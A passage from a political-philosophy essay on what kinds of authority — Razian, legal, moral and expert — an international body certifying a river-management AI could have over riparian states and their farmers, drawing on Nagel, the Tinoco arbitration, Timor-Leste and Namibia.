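The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected to Raz's argument, saying that expertise does not give anyone a right to issue orders. Raz accepted that on some matters, such as whom to marry, deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well. A country might feel this way about its constitution, though probably not about the routine operation of a sluice gate.

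A more practical difficulty is whose reasons the AI serves. A schedule that reduces C's harvest to give B more electricity may be the best one for the river as a whole without helping C's operator act on her own reasons. She has some reason to care about B, but C's farmers may dispute how much. Raz's theory therefore supports the AI best on aims that everyone along the river shares, such as avoiding floods. And since he asks whether each person does better by obeying, a certificate would have to show that people in C do better too, not only that the average score is high.

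In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), Thomas Nagel argued that people owe each other full economic justice, including a fair distribution of wealth, only if they live under a common sovereign that coerces them and acts in their name. He thought international bodies do not create this duty because they are bargains between governments, though everyone still owes strangers basic humanitarian help. He expected that unjust global institutions would have to come before any global justice. Powerful states would tolerate them because the institutions served their interests, and other people would then try to reform them.

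Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel replied in 2006 that a body making important rules for people may owe them at least a hearing and some consideration of their interests, even if it does not owe them equal shares.

The river AI would not fit neatly into Nagel's distinction. As long as it only sends schedules to two governments, it resembles the bodies he had in mind. Once it can fine a farmer in B, it coerces her directly, and she can fairly ask why she gets less water than a farmer in A. She would find "your government agreed" a weak answer. Giving the AI more power raises the standard it has to meet, even if its decisions stay the same.

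### Governments that do not represent their people

Suppose a general seizes power in B and signs the river treaty. Legally, B is now a member. Under international law, a government's power to act for a country depends mostly on whether it controls the country, not on how it gained control. In 1923 William Howard Taft, the American chief justice, arbitrated a dispute over contracts made by Federico Tinoco, who had taken power in Costa Rica in a coup. Taft held that Tinoco's government could bind the country because it had governed it in fact. But he rejected a bank's claim for repayment because the bank had known the money was for Tinoco himself.

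There is a practical reason why international law lets unrepresentative governments make treaties. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024. If only representative governments could make treaties, about half of the world's countries could make none.

Morally, a lot depends on whether the act needed the people's consent. If a burglar is living in your house and it catches fire, he can call the fire brigade, and the firefighters may come in without asking who owns the place. But if he sells the house, the sale is invalid. Similarly, the general's signature can bring B's villages a flood-warning system, which is justified by the lives it saves, but it cannot give an AI a moral right to ration their water for thirty years.

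Buchanan and Keohane argued that requiring every state's consent would give a "legitimacy veto to tyrannies". Even while the general is in power, the river body could be legitimate because of its other members, its conduct and its openness, but the general's signature would add little to its legitimacy.

The League of Nations mandates give reason for caution about going further and letting an impartial body speak for B's people, even though it would be unlikely to represent them worse than the general does. The League's founders described the inhabitants of former colonies as "not yet able to stand by themselves" and chose foreign governments, including South Africa's, to look after them.

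Impartiality alone would not give an international body standing. A judge with no stake in a family quarrel still has no right to walk into the family's home and settle it. When the UN governed Timor-Leste from 1999 to 2002, it had a better claim to govern than most outsiders. More than 78% of voters there had just chosen to leave Indonesia, and the UN had no wish to keep the territory. Timorese leaders still complained that they had too little say, and in 2000 the UN brought some of them into a joint cabinet.

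In the Namibia case, the International Court of Justice described the Namibians as an injured people who had to look to the international community for help. But it relied on South Africa's breach of a particular trust, and did not suggest that the UN could remove a government simply for failing to represent its people. The lack of the Namibians' own consent remained a defect until they could vote in 1989.

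A river treaty could at least avoid relying too heavily on the general. While he ruled, B's membership could cover flood warnings and inspections but not rationing. B's first freely elected government could have the right to leave with a month's notice. Farmers in B could also complain directly to the body, because the general is unlikely to complain on their behalf.

### What each kind of standing would add to a certificate

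A body can have more legal power than its members, contrary to the sceptic's claim. The river body could order A to release water even after A had voted against the release, which B could never do alone. But the body's powers would come from law that states make together, and very little of that law would apply to C unless most of the world had joined. Legal power would make the certificate enforceable. Without that power, a dam operator in A could treat the AI's schedule as advice.

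An international body can also have more moral legitimacy than its members, especially if some of them are badly governed, because a fair agreement, good conduct and outside scrutiny all contribute to it. That legitimacy would give the operator a reason to follow a schedule she thinks is mistaken, even when nobody is checking. A body that relied on penalties alone would have to inspect every sluice. But legitimacy can differ from one group to another. The same certificate might give farmers in B a good reason to obey the AI but give farmers in C, whom nobody consulted, no reason to.

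An international body can surpass its members most easily in expertise. Suppose nine national regulators each judge an AI correctly 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right about 98% of the time. In practice, regulators often make the same mistakes, as the Europeans and Americans did with the 737 MAX. If all nine read the same developer's report, their combined judgment may be little more reliable than one regulator's. The body would have to make sure that some of them ran their own tests before seeing anyone else's.

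This kind of standing would give people a reason to believe that the AI works, and it is the only one of the three that crosses a border without anyone's agreement. C's hydrologists could use the body's test results without recognising its certificate, and stop using them if they turned out to be wrong. If farmers in C trust the body's engineers more than their own water ministry, they have good grounds to demand that the ministry listen to the engineers, but their trust does not authorise the engineers or the engineers' AI to run C's dam.
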